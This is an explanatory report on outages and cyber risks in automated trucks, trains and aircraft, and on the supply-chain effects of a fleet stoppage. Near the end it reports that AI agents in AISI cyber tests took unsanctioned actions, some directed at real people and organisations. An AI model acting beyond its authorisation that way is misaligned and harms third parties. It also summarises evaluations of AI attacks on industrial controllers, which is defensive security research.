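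The communications failure began at about 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time, according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026). Controllers shut down the affected systems, and the FAA halted departures at 3:54. More than 3,000 flights bound for American airports were already in the air, according to The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026). Those flights continued, while staff kept other aircraft on the ground to stop the workload from growing. Officials found no sign of an attack.

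By 8 p.m., the tracking service FlightAware had counted more than 10,000 delays and 5,000 cancellations, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., but disruption continued into the next day because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

The halt came three days after the FAA extended SMART, its AI planning tool, to all its regional centres. The tool's maker, Air Space Intelligence, said the software had played no part in the halt, and neither the FAA nor L3Harris has since suggested otherwise.

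### Robotaxis in a blackout

Driverless trucks are too few to have produced a comparable fleet-wide failure, so the best evidence for road vehicles comes from robotaxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a blackout that cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and some robotaxis run by Waymo, the largest American operator, stopped in the road.

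Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They passed through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but at some of them a car sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a queue formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

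Waymo's software was still working, and its cars were asking remote assistants for confirmation at broken traffic lights. This is a reasonable precaution at one light, but requests at thousands of lights overloaded the assistants. The company said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check at some junctions, so the software has to be good at judging what other drivers will do.

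In May 2026, Waymo paused its service in several cities because of flooding. Human drivers also misjudge water on the road, but they don't all make the same mistake. If one robotaxi mistakes deep water for a wet road, others with the same software may do so too. A company therefore has good reason to pause service even in cities where no car has had a problem yet. Pausing early also keeps cars at a depot, where they are much easier to deal with than when stopped in the street.

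Truck companies have even more reason to withdraw vehicles before conditions become too difficult, because a stopped tractor-trailer blocks more of the road than a car and is harder to tow.

### A fault in someone else's software

A control system can also keep working while the businesses around it stop. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. According to the company's analysis, part of its software was designed to read 21 inputs but received only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million devices.

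CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many computers crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If this took 15 minutes per machine, a company with 10,000 affected computers would need 2,500 hours of work, or about 25 hours from each of 100 people. Spare computers with the same security software didn't help, because they had received the same update.

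The FAA's air traffic control systems kept running, but airlines lost computers they used to check in passengers and assign crews. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because it had trouble working out where its crews were and who could legally fly. Other large American airlines recovered sooner. The same initial fault did very different amounts of damage, depending on how much work each airline had to do to restart its schedule.

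Releasing the update to a small number of machines first would have limited the damage, and CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases. The same method would suit a fleet of driverless trucks. If a bad update reaches five of 200 trucks, the company has to recover only those five and can keep the others on the old version.

### What stopping protects

In these outages, stopping or slowing traffic gave people time to find the fault. On 13 November, Duffy had told the FAA to halt flights unless it was completely sure they were safe, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). This was the right decision, because a radar display that is sometimes wrong can be more dangerous than a blank one, which controllers know not to rely on. If the display shows an out-of-date position, a controller may turn one aircraft towards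 another.

Regulators can pay too little attention to the disruption caused when a system stops. Before the British failure, the CAA chose not to audit upgrades to the flight-planning system, largely because the upgrades changed little and it expected any failure to have little effect on safety. It was right about safety, but the backup arrangements left NATS with less than a tenth of its normal capacity to process flight plans. The panel recommended that the regulator consider such losses when choosing what to audit. An airline representative told the panel that "safety cannot be an excuse for inefficiency". This is unfair to the staff who restricted traffic that day, but it is a reasonable complaint about a backup system that would inevitably repeat the original's error.

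Stopping can also be dangerous. Passengers on cancelled flights may be separated from the medicine in their luggage, and a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance.

Some faults would be harder to notice than these. The flight-planning software detected an impossible route, and controllers saw that their radar was unreliable. But if a network fault moved one aircraft's symbol by a few miles and the rest of the screen looked normal, controllers would have no obvious reason to stop traffic.

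## Could an attacker take over trucks, trains or aircraft?

Attackers have repeatedly stopped trains and given aircraft false positions. There is no public record of anyone taking control of an airliner in flight or a fleet of trucks by hacking.

An attack can have four outcomes, from easiest to hardest: stopping vehicles, giving them a false location, steering one of them, and steering many. Stopping is easier than steering partly because trains and driverless trucks stop when something seems wrong, so an attacker only has to trigger that response. Steering one requires sending false commands that pass every safety check.

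Adding independent checks, any of which can stop a truck, makes the truck harder for an attacker to steer but easier to stop. Suppose a truck has three such checks. If an attacker has a 10% chance of setting off each one, the chance of stopping the truck is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the attacker instead has a 10% chance of getting past each check, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. The checks protect a fleet less well than they protect a single truck, because someone who gets past them on one truck can probably get past them on every truck with the same software.

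Aircraft can't stop in flight, so an attack that halts aviation does it by keeping aircraft on the ground.

### False alarms on the railway

Polish trains brake when they receive an emergency radio signal called "radio-stop". In August 2023, unauthorized people sent the signal over an unencrypted channel and stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin at about 11:30 one night; traffic resumed at around 2 a.m., according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. That Sunday, police arrested two men over signals that halted five passenger trains and a freight train near Białystok, according to The Republic's *Poland is investigating disruptions to train traffic from unauthorized radio signals*. Two days later, false signals stopped 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*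 (2023).

The Russian anthem reportedly played over some railway radios, and Poland's security service investigated possible sabotage. One of the arrested men was a police officer, and a cybersecurity website said the incident was probably a prank, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). The senders could make trains brake, but couldn't speed them up or send them down another track. Nobody was hurt.

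Encryption helps only if someone maintains it. A false alarm stopped four high-speed trains in Taiwan on 5 April 2026 (the date is from the Russian magazine Xakep). The trains stood for 48 minutes, according to Red Uno's *Un estudiante hackea trenes de alta velocidad y paraliza la red* (2026). Police accuse a 23-year-old student of imitating one of the railway's radios, and he says he pressed the button by accident. Futurism's *College Kid Shuts Down High Speed Trains With a Laptop* reports that the railway hadn't changed a set of cryptographic keys in 19 years.

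An attacker can stop trains without hacking anything. In September 2026, suspected saboteurs disrupted much of the Dutch network by placing objects on the track at about 30 locations, according to CNA's *Dutch rail network crippled by suspected sabotage* (2026). The signalling equipment could no longer determine whether a train was on the affected sections, so the signals turned red, as they should. ProRail, which manages the tracks, knew which sections were affected but not where the objects were, so its staff had to inspect each section from end to end.

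A safe-stop design helps only if something detects the danger. In Michigan Public's *Russia's hybrid warfare rattles Poland and NATO* (2026), a police officer says a train driver in Poland saw that an explosion had damaged the track just in time to stop. Signalling equipment can detect some broken rails, but not every kind of damage. A train like Rio Tinto's, whose onboard detector reacts only after an impact, might not have stopped in time.

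### The device on the last car

A radio device on the last car of American freight trains sends brake data to the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear. In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the radio link doesn't properly verify who sent a command. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an attacker could cause a sudden stop or "induce brake failure". The agency knew of no such attack and said that nobody could carry one out remotely, meaning from outside radio range.

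The weakness would give an attacker some control over the brakes, but not the throttle or switches. A sudden stop is riskier for a long freight train than for a Polish passenger train, because uneven braking strains the couplings. Brake failure would be much worse, but CISA doesn't estimate how likely it is.

SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports a claim by Neil Smith, one of the two researchers credited with reporting the problem, that an attacker could "shut down the entire national railway system". CISA's Chris Butera disagrees, telling SecurityWeek that an attack requires physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment, which makes widespread attacks difficult without many people across the country.

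Butera is more convincing about the national network. If one transmitter could reach trains along 20 miles of track, covering the 57,536 route miles that require positive train control would take nearly 2,900 transmitters. But a few could still cause serious local disruption, and Smith argues convincingly that the industry waited too long. He reported the weakness in 2012, and says he has since learned that someone else had reported it in 2005. He says the Association of American Railroads wanted real-world rather than laboratory proof. That was unreasonable, because getting such proof would have meant interfering with the brakes of a working train.

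Siemens, which makes some of the equipment, plans no software fix because the weakness is in a standard that several manufacturers share. Railroads will have to upgrade about 25,000 units in locomotives and 45,000 at the ends of trains. The work was due to begin in 2026, but Smith told Cybersecurity Dive that the new systems wouldn't be ready until 2027 at the earliest. He expects replacement to take five to seven years, according to CyberInsider's *CISA warns of 12-year-old flaw that could halt trains across the US*. If it takes six, railroads would have to replace nearly 12,000 units a year, and many trains would still have the old link after three years.

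### False positions in the air

Aircraft use faint signals from GPS and similar satellites to find their position and the time. Jamming drowns out these signals, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position, which is more dangerous because the crew may not notice immediately.

Estimates of how often spoofing happens vary widely. EASA counted about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to an airport. *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), the RNT Foundation's summary of an *Aviation Week* article, adds an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000. The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS. Monitoring data presented at a workshop of ICAO (2026), the UN aviation agency, suggests that pilots report few incidents. From December 2025 to May 2026, they reported between 2.6%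 and 8.1% of the interference that equipment detected.

Counts that include jamming are also high. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents worldwide in 2024. It also reports a finding by IATA, the airlines' trade association, that interference nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025 across regions including Eastern Europe and the Middle East. A report by six countries, described in GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, blames Russia for interference around the Baltic that disrupted nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, or about 1,000 a day. The problem has spread well beyond war zones, and IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) lists airspace around Delhi, Mumbai, Recife and Iceland.

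Whoever transmits the false signal doesn't control the aircraft. Crews can navigate with ground-based radio beacons or with inertial sensors, which calculate position from the aircraft's movements and typically drift by about a mile each hour. Controllers can also check the aircraft's position by radar where radar coverage exists. Much of the interference near wars is probably aimed at drones and missiles, so the senders may not care which airliners they affect.

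False positions can still cause dangerous mistakes. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic service providers, describes an aircraft that left the altitude its controller had assigned. The effects can also persist after the spoofing signal is gone. According to the ICAO workshop, of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea, about 10% were still broadcasting positions with the lowest integrity grade when they reached oceanic airspace. Radar doesn't cover most of the ocean, so controllers there depend heavily on the positions aircraft report.

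EASA (2026) has since added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to its safety bulletin on interference. These should help a crew explain quickly that its position data is unreliable. A remote pilot would find the same problem harder to handle, because they have no window to look out of and may be relying on the same false position to follow the flight.

GPS spoofing should matter less to trucks like Aurora's, which also find their position by comparing sensor readings with a map. American positive train control relies mainly on GPS to locate trains, so a false position could make the system brake unnecessarily or fail to enforce a limit. The engineer would still be driving and could obey the signals without the system.

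### From one truck to a worm

The best public evidence on hijacking a truck concerns the electronic logging devices that record drivers' hours. US law requires these devices, which connect to the network that a truck's computers use to exchange messages. *Commercial Vehicle Electronic Logging Device Security* (Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily, 2024) showed that an attacker could wirelessly make a common type of device send any message on this network. It also showed that an attacker could replace the device's software, and warned that malicious software might spread from one truck to another.

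The researchers demonstrated the weaknesses on one real truck at a private airfield but tested the spread between devices only on development boards, according to an account by Jepson and colleagues. The work therefore shows that an outsider can get messages into a truck, but not that a worm could spread through a working fleet.

The effect of those messages depends on which commands the truck's other computers accept. In 2015, the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took partial control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network. They could stop the engine from driving the wheels on a highway, but they could disable the brakes only at low speed and turn the steering wheel only in reverse. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles because the Jeep they tested wasn't the only vehicle with the weakness.

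A driver can also resist a false steering command if the steering wheel is mechanically connected to the road wheels. A truck with an empty cab has to accept steering commands from a computer at highway speed, with nobody there to resist a false one. Without that physical barrier, it is much more important that a logging device or entertainment system can't send messages to the computers that steer and brake.

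### Routes to a whole fleet

An attacker who has to be near each vehicle can't easily reach hundreds of them. An attacker would most plausibly reach a whole fleet through systems that already communicate with every vehicle.

| Route | What an attacker might gain | Main defences | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates | The same harmful code on every vehicle | Signed updates, staged releases | Stolen signing keys, code that acts later |
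| Fleet-management server | False destinations, or an order to stop | Limits on remote commands | A permitted command can still do harm |
| Remote-assistance centre | Bad advice, or no help at all | Vehicle checks each suggestion | Long queues of stopped vehicles |
| Shared supplier | Access to several companies at once | Isolation, a second supplier | Cost, and less capacity while isolated |

A company signs an update with a secret key, and the vehicle installs it only if the signature matches. This stops an outsider from sending forged software, but not from altering the software before the company signs it. In 2020, attackers did this to SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers received the altered version. NotPetya, the malware that hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, also spread first through a supplier's update.

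Staged releases, which CrowdStrike adopted after its faulty update, protect better against mistakes than against a patient attacker. They limit the damage only if the harmful code acts quickly, and an attacker can write code that does nothing for a month, by which time every truck may have it.

A separate safety computer can protect trucks that already have the harmful code. It should run simple software that ordinary updates can't change, and it should be able to apply the brakes regardless of what the main computer commands, for example if an obstacle is too close. Positive train control already does a similar job on trains. A safety computer couldn't catch everything, such as a truck carrying medicine to the wrong city while staying within every limit on speed and distance.

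Companies can also limit what a remote command does, as Aurora does by letting its trucks reject unsafe suggestions. An impostor with a remote pilot's access to a cargo aircraft could do far more than one with an Aurora assistant's access, because the pilot must be able to change the aircraft's course and altitude. A company could require two people to approve any order that stops more than ten trucks. This would make a hostile stop harder, but if the trucks had a real fault, each would travel about 1.7 km during a one-minute wait for the second approval.

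The attack on airport check-in software in September 2025 shows how a problem at one supplier can spread to several airports. Ransomware, which locks up data until the owner pays, hit MUSE, a Collins Aerospace system that airlines use to share check-in desks and kiosks. DW's *Airport cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency confirmed the ransomware attack. According to Computer Weekly, it caused disruption at Heathrow, Berlin, Brussels and Dublin. The attackers disrupted check-in and baggage drop but did not gain control of aircraft or air traffic control.

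Berlin's airport cut its connections to the supplier, and Brussels checked in passengers by hand, according to Michigan Public's *Cyberattack disrupts check-in systems at major European airports* (2025). Disconnecting worked because staff could still do the job by hand, though more slowly. Brussels cancelled about 10% of its flights until it began installing a replacement on 29 September, according to the encyclopedia article *Collins Aerospace cyberattack*. A trucking company that disconnected its fleet would lose remote assistance. Its trucks would need to finish their trips or stop safely on their own, and the company would need drivers to collect any that stopped.

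Railways also depend on shared networks. A radio failure in June 2026 stopped every train in Germany, though SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026) reports no evidence of an attack. An attacker who caused the same failure could stop a country's trains without taking control of any of them.

### AI systems as attackers

Attacking a control system takes expertise and many hours of work, and AI could supply some of both. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on small simulated networks. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

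In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, completed the company attack in three of ten attempts but failed Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, a newer version completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. With only ten attempts, its true success rate on Cooling Tower could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence.

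These results fall far short of a fleet takeover. AISI gave the models network access at the start, the networks had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. A real attacker would have to get in, avoid detection, and then deal with vehicles that have their own safety systems and can stop. AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (*PLCBench*, 2026) tested a later stage of an attack. They gave AI agents network access to four real industrial controllers, each running simulated processes such as filling a tank, and asked them to cause a harmful state and sustain it. The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs. In 98 runs, they couldn't read valid data from the controller. In another 62, they changed a relevant setting but couldn't keep the process in the harmful state for the required time.

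The harmful states often fell just short of the limits that triggered automatic protection. In one process, the water level became harmful at 85%, but the protection forced a recovery only at 90%. A truck's safety computer could have a similar gap if it only prevented speeds above 70 mph, because the truck could still drive through a work zone at 65. Zhou and colleagues recommend safety mechanisms that don't depend on settings an attacker can change through the same controller. Their experiment included neither human operators nor the proposed defences, so it doesn't measure how well either would work.

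AI agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. In AISI's tests in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some directed at real people and organisations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

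Some researchers think the risk is near because such skills are spreading quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that people without expertise can now carry out attacks that once required it, though they also want tests with active defenders. AISI found that recent models that anyone can download match the cyber skills of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a freely available model could match May's Cooling Tower result by around the end of 2026. Zhou and colleagues expect unfamiliar protocols and missing documentation to slow AI agents but not stop them.

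Butera's assessment of the end-of-train device illustrates the opposing view that physical control systems are a strong barrier. AI weakens only part of that barrier, because it could supply knowledge of the protocol but someone would still have to take a transmitter to the railway. A fleet-management server has no such protection if an attacker can reach it over the internet. To have a similar barrier, driverless trucks would need brakes and onboard safety checks that no remote command can switch off.

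## What would a stoppage do to supply chains, and could people take over again?

If every driverless truck in the United States stopped today because of a fault or an attack, hardly any shops would run short of goods. A future stoppage could do much more harm, depending on the share of freight that automated vehicles carried by then, how long buyers could wait, and how many people could still do the work manually.

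### What each mode carries

The United States moved about 19.9 billion tons of freight worth $24.9 trillion in 2024, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Statistics Annual Report 2025* (2025). The table's weight and value figures come from the same report. Its shares by distance are for 2023 and come from the Congressional Research Service's *Surface Freight Transportation* (2025). They are shares of ton-miles (one ton carried one mile).

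| Mode | Weight | Ton-miles | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 65% | 44% | 73% |
| Rail | 8% | 19% | 3% |
| Air | 0.04% | Part of the remaining 27% | 3% |
| Pipeline and water | 24% | Most of the remaining 27% | 8% |
| Several modes, and mail | 3% | 10% | 13% |

The rail figures leave out containers that travel partly by truck, which are counted in the last row. On journeys of more than 500 miles, rail and combined modes carry more freight than trucks alone. But the Census Bureau estimates that 56.4% of tonnage travelled less than 50 miles in 2022. Driverless trucks are designed mainly for long highway routes, so most of the country's tonnage is outside their market for now.

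Planes carry very little freight by weight, but it is worth more than $100,000 a ton on average, compared with about $1,400 for goods on trucks. Freighters carried nearly 58% of international air cargo worldwide in 2025, according to IATA's *Air Cargo Market Analysis* (2025), and passenger aircraft carried the rest. The passenger share has probably fallen since. The July 2026 issue reported that freighter traffic that month was 13.9% higher than a year earlier, while cargo in passenger holds was 7% lower, partly because of disruption to passenger flights.

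A halt to passenger flights would cause a shortage of cargo space even if every freighter kept flying. In 2025, international freighters filled 63.7% of their capacity. If they could fill 80%, the extra cargo would equal about 15% of the world's normal air cargo traffic, or only about a third of what passenger aircraft carry. Freighters may not reach 80%, because light, bulky goods can fill an aircraft before it reaches its weight limit.

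### Which goods run short first?

Tonnage is a poor guide to how much harm a shortage would do. Gravel makes up about a tenth of American freight by weight, but a week without gravel deliveries would mostly delay construction. Pharmaceuticals rank third by value but aren't among the top ten commodities by weight.

Three things matter more than weight. One is the size of the buyer's stock. If a business holds S days of supply, uses u times its normal amount each day and still receives r times its normal deliveries, its stock lasts:

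T = S/(u − r)

Suppose a petrol station holds two days of fuel and its deliveries fall by 15%. At normal demand, it runs dry after about 13 days. If worried drivers buy 50% more than usual, it runs dry in about three days. Panic buying can therefore do more damage than the original loss of deliveries.

Some goods also can't be stockpiled to cover a delay, because they decay in storage. Hospitals use a radioactive material called technetium-99m for medical scans. It comes from molybdenum-99, which loses half its radioactivity every 66 hours, and much of the American supply arrives by air from foreign reactors. After a 48-hour delay, only about 60% of the molybdenum-99 is left.

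The last factor is whether the buyer has another way to get the goods. The Congressional Research Service notes that customers with a direct rail connection may have access to only one railroad. A water-treatment plant that receives chlorine by rail can't easily switch to trucks, since few carriers have the tanks and trained drivers to move it. Many companies also keep stocks small to save money, so they depend more on punctual deliveries.

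### Estimating the loss

A simple formula shows how large a stoppage would have to be to matter nationally:

L = d × (a × f − r)

Here *a* is the share of freight that software carries, *f* is the fraction of that share that a single cause stops, and *d* is the length of the stoppage in days. The replacement share *r* is the share of normal freight that spare capacity and other modes can take over. *L* is the missing freight, measured in days of normal traffic. If *r* is larger than *a* × *f*, no freight is missing overall.

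American combination trucks (tractors pulling trailers) drove 192.5 billion miles in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Annual Vehicle Distance Traveled in Miles and Related Data* (2026). Aurora aims to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. If each drove 225,000 miles a year, they would cover 45 million miles, or 0.023% of the total. If all 200 stopped for three days and no other trucks replaced them, the lost mileage would equal what the country's combination trucks normally drive in about one minute.

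*Aurora Innovation Aktie* reports that Aurora aims to have 30,000 trucks by 2030. At the same mileage of 225,000 miles per truck a year, they would drive 6.75 billion miles, or 3.5% of the national total. A three-day stop would remove about two and a half hours' worth of national trucking, and human drivers could make up for it by driving about 4% more. Both the fleet size and the mileage are hopes. The average combination truck covers about 55,000 miles a year, and at that rate 30,000 trucks would account for less than 1% of the total.

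A stoppage can cause serious local losses that national figures don't show. A factory that receives eight of its ten daily loads of parts from one driverless fleet loses 80% of its supply when that fleet stops, and spare trucks in another state may not help.

Suppose software has taken over half of long-haul trucking, and two suppliers share this work equally. Official mileage figures don't separate long-haul trips, but Interstate mileage is a rough substitute, and it makes up 57% of all combination-truck mileage. Half of that is about 28% of the total, so each supplier's software would drive about 14%.

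To estimate the replacement share, suppose human drivers can drive 5% more, the surviving supplier can run its trucks 20% more, and railroads can take on freight that normally accounts for 1% of truck mileage. These figures are guesses, but they show which factors matter most.

| What stops for ten days | Normal mileage stopped | Mileage replaced | Shortfall | Freight missing after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
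| One supplier | 14.2% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 0.7 days of trucking |
| Both suppliers | 28.4% | 4.6% | 23.8% | 2.4 days of trucking |

If a common-mode failure stopped both suppliers, the shortfall would be more than three times as large as if only one stopped, because the best replacement for one supplier is the other. Such a failure could come from a shared mapping service or cloud provider, which attackers might also use to reach a whole fleet.

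Railroads could eventually carry much more freight. According to an industry analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service, as many as 23 million truckloads travelling 250 to 750 miles could move partly by rail if shippers chose. But shippers would need containers, terminal space and trucks at both ends, and few could arrange all of that within ten days.

Recovery would take longer than the stoppage. If carriers could move 5% more freight than normal, they would need about two weeks to clear the backlog if one supplier had failed and nearly seven weeks if both had. The backlog would clear sooner if customers cancelled orders in the meantime.

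The stopped trucks would also be in the way. A truck that covers 225,000 miles a year at 60 mph is moving for about ten hours a day, so about 52,000 of one supplier's 121,000 trucks would be on the road at any moment. Texas already requires operators to plan how emergency services can contact the support team, remove a truck safely and arrange towing, according to Financial Express, but plans for single breakdowns wouldn't be enough for a stoppage this large. If 2,000 recovery crews each cleared six trucks a day, the work would take more than four days.

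The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 was a small example of this problem. Crews had to clear about 60 Waymo cars from the streets by hand, and one stopped car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian report on an investigation by *Fast Company* magazine.

### What real stoppages did

The Canadian rail shutdown of 2024 is a good test of the formula. On 22 August, Canadian National (CN) and Canadian Pacific Kansas City (CPKC) locked out their workers in a dispute over safety and scheduling. The two railways carry an estimated 90 to 95% of Canada's rail shipments, according to *Rail strike leaves ripples in supply chains*, a web page from project44, which sells shipment tracking. The labour board ordered the railways to resume service, and the shutdown lasted four days.

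If 92% of rail freight stopped for four of August's 31 days, and nothing replaced it, the month's traffic should have fallen by about 12%. Statistics Canada's *Railway carloadings, August 2024* (2024) reported a drop of 10.9% from a year earlier, to 27.8 million tonnes, the lowest August figure in more than ten years. The true drop was probably smaller, because the agency's *Railway carloadings, August 2025* (2025) reported 30.2 million tonnes as a 4.5% rise, which implies a revised 2024 figure of about 28.9 million. Some of the delayed freight evidently moved before the month ended.

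Container traffic fell more than bulk traffic. Over the month, containers fell by 15% and other carloads by 7%, according to the Railway Association of Canada's *2024 Q3 RAC Quarterly Report* (2024). In the week that included the first three days of the shutdown, containers fell by 28% and other carloads by 22%, while American railroads handled 9.5% more traffic than a year earlier. Trains' *U.S. weekly rail traffic climbs again* (2024) suggests that the Canadian shutdown probably explains part of that increase. Bloomberg News (2024) reported that CN expected a full recovery to take several weeks, although the railway was also catching up on problems dating from April.

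The goods most dependent on rail lost service before the lockout began. In the days leading up to it, both companies stopped accepting some hazardous and refrigerated shipments so that these wouldn't be stranded on the line. A supplier of water-treatment chemicals therefore faced a stoppage longer than the official four days.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States closed its airspace to civil aircraft for about two days. A Toyota plant in Indiana came within hours of stopping because it was waiting for steering sensors normally flown in from Germany. American banks still flew paper cheques around the country in 2001, and the Federal Reserve credited the receiving banks before it had collected all the money. While aircraft were grounded, the uncollected amount rose to more than $40 billion, many times its usual level. The sensors and cheques weighed too little to be noticeable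 in freight tonnage figures.

In a more recent aviation disruption, other carriers made up only part of the lost traffic. In March 2026, conflict cut the traffic of Middle Eastern cargo carriers by 54.3% from a year earlier, according to the March issue of IATA's *Air Cargo Market Analysis* (2026). They lost 1,742 million tonne-kilometres, while carriers in Asia Pacific, Europe, Africa and Latin America together gained about 640 million, a little over a third of the loss. Part of that gain would probably have happened anyway. World air cargo traffic fell by 4.8%.

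Britain's driver shortage in 2021 was a partial stoppage caused by a lack of people. The Office for National Statistics estimated that the number of heavy-truck drivers had fallen by about 16% in four years, from 321,000 to 268,000. The Road Haulage Association, a trade group, estimated the shortage at 100,000. That September, BP said that nearly a third of its petrol stations had run out of the main fuels.

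Refineries still had fuel, but deliveries had become less reliable, and motorists rushed to fill up when they heard. If 30 million motorists each bought an extra 15 litres, they would take 450 million litres, roughly half a normal week's sales. The government brought in soldiers to drive tankers. In the two-supplier scenario, losing one supplier would remove about the same share of trucking overnight, without years of warning.

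In 2017 the NotPetya malware hit Maersk, whose ships made up nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity (Columbia SIPA, 2022). The ships could still sail, but staff at many of its port terminals couldn't identify the containers, so trucks queued outside the gates. Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that volumes fell by only 20% during those days because staff handled the rest by hand. If that is right, Maersk lost the equivalent of about two days of normal business. The figure is the company's own, but it suggests that staff can do much of the work without their computers.

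Maersk was also lucky. The malware wiped nearly all the servers that held copies of the company's directory of users and computers. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, one server in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it.

Estimates made before a stoppage deserve more caution. In 2022, when the railroads wanted Congress to prevent a national rail strike, the industry's trade group, the Association of American Railroads, said a strike would cost more than $2 billion a day. That is about the value of all the goods that travel only by rail in a day. A delay rarely destroys a shipment's whole value, though a missing part can stop a factory that makes far more valuable goods. The association also said that replacing the trains would take more than 460,000 extra trucks a day. That is about 13% of the combination trucks registered in the country, so trucks could replace only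 a small part of the railroads' work.

### How a shock reaches other companies

In *Pirates without borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) studied the most damaging cyberattack in history at the time and found that it harmed the customers of the companies it hit. The fall in profits across the supply chain was four times the initial fall at those companies. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

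Companies with cash reserves or a bank credit line coped better. Money can pay wages while a factory waits for a missing part, or buy a more expensive replacement. The attack also led to lasting changes in who bought from whom. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), by the same economists, notes that attacks on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the meat producer JBS halted operations for only several days but caused much longer bottlenecks.

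In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) similarly found that suppliers hit by natural disasters caused larger losses for their customers when the suppliers made specialised products. This explains why a missing steering sensor, which is harder to replace than a load of standard timber, could threaten production at a car plant.

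These findings don't give a multiplier for a trucking stoppage. If a truck fleet fails, its customers can hire other carriers, whereas customers of a specialised parts maker may have no other supplier. But if the fleet serves thousands of companies, its failure could disrupt many of their suppliers at once, and the suppliers they would normally turn to instead might also be waiting for trucks. The fourfold figure is therefore a reason not to count only the carrier's own losses.

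### Could drivers take the trucks back?

Manual reversion, the return to human operation, requires licensed people who are in practice, controls they can use, and a procedure that works without the failed computers. Most of today's driverless trucks have ordinary cabs, so a driver could take one over if its steering and brakes still worked. The proposed federal rules for vehicles without manual controls would eventually allow trucks that a driver could not take over.

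Finding people ready to drive would be the harder problem. In the two-supplier scenario, each supplier's trucks would do the work of about 270,000 drivers, each covering 100,000 miles a year. Former drivers could return, but their medical certificates expire within two years, and they can hold a commercial licence without having driven a truck recently. The evidence on skill loss comes mostly from pilots, but someone who hasn't reversed a trailer for five years will probably need practice.

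The pool of drivers is already under pressure from a crackdown on "non-domiciled" commercial licences, which states issue mostly to foreign citizens with permission to work. Federal regulators estimated in 2025 that their restrictions would eventually remove about 190,000 drivers. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, describes the crackdown as one side of a bind for the trucking industry.

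A reserve wouldn't need to replace every driver. If each supplier kept 27,000 reserve drivers, a tenth of the number it had replaced, they could carry a tenth of the stopped freight. That might be enough for medicine, fuel and water-treatment chemicals if someone had already decided which loads should go first. Paying each driver $5,000 a year for two weeks of real driving would cost the supplier $135 million a year, or about half a cent for each mile its trucks drove. Kodiak, by comparison, plans to charge 97 cents a mile for its software. No single carrier has much reason to pay for a reserve, though, because most of the benefit would go to the public.

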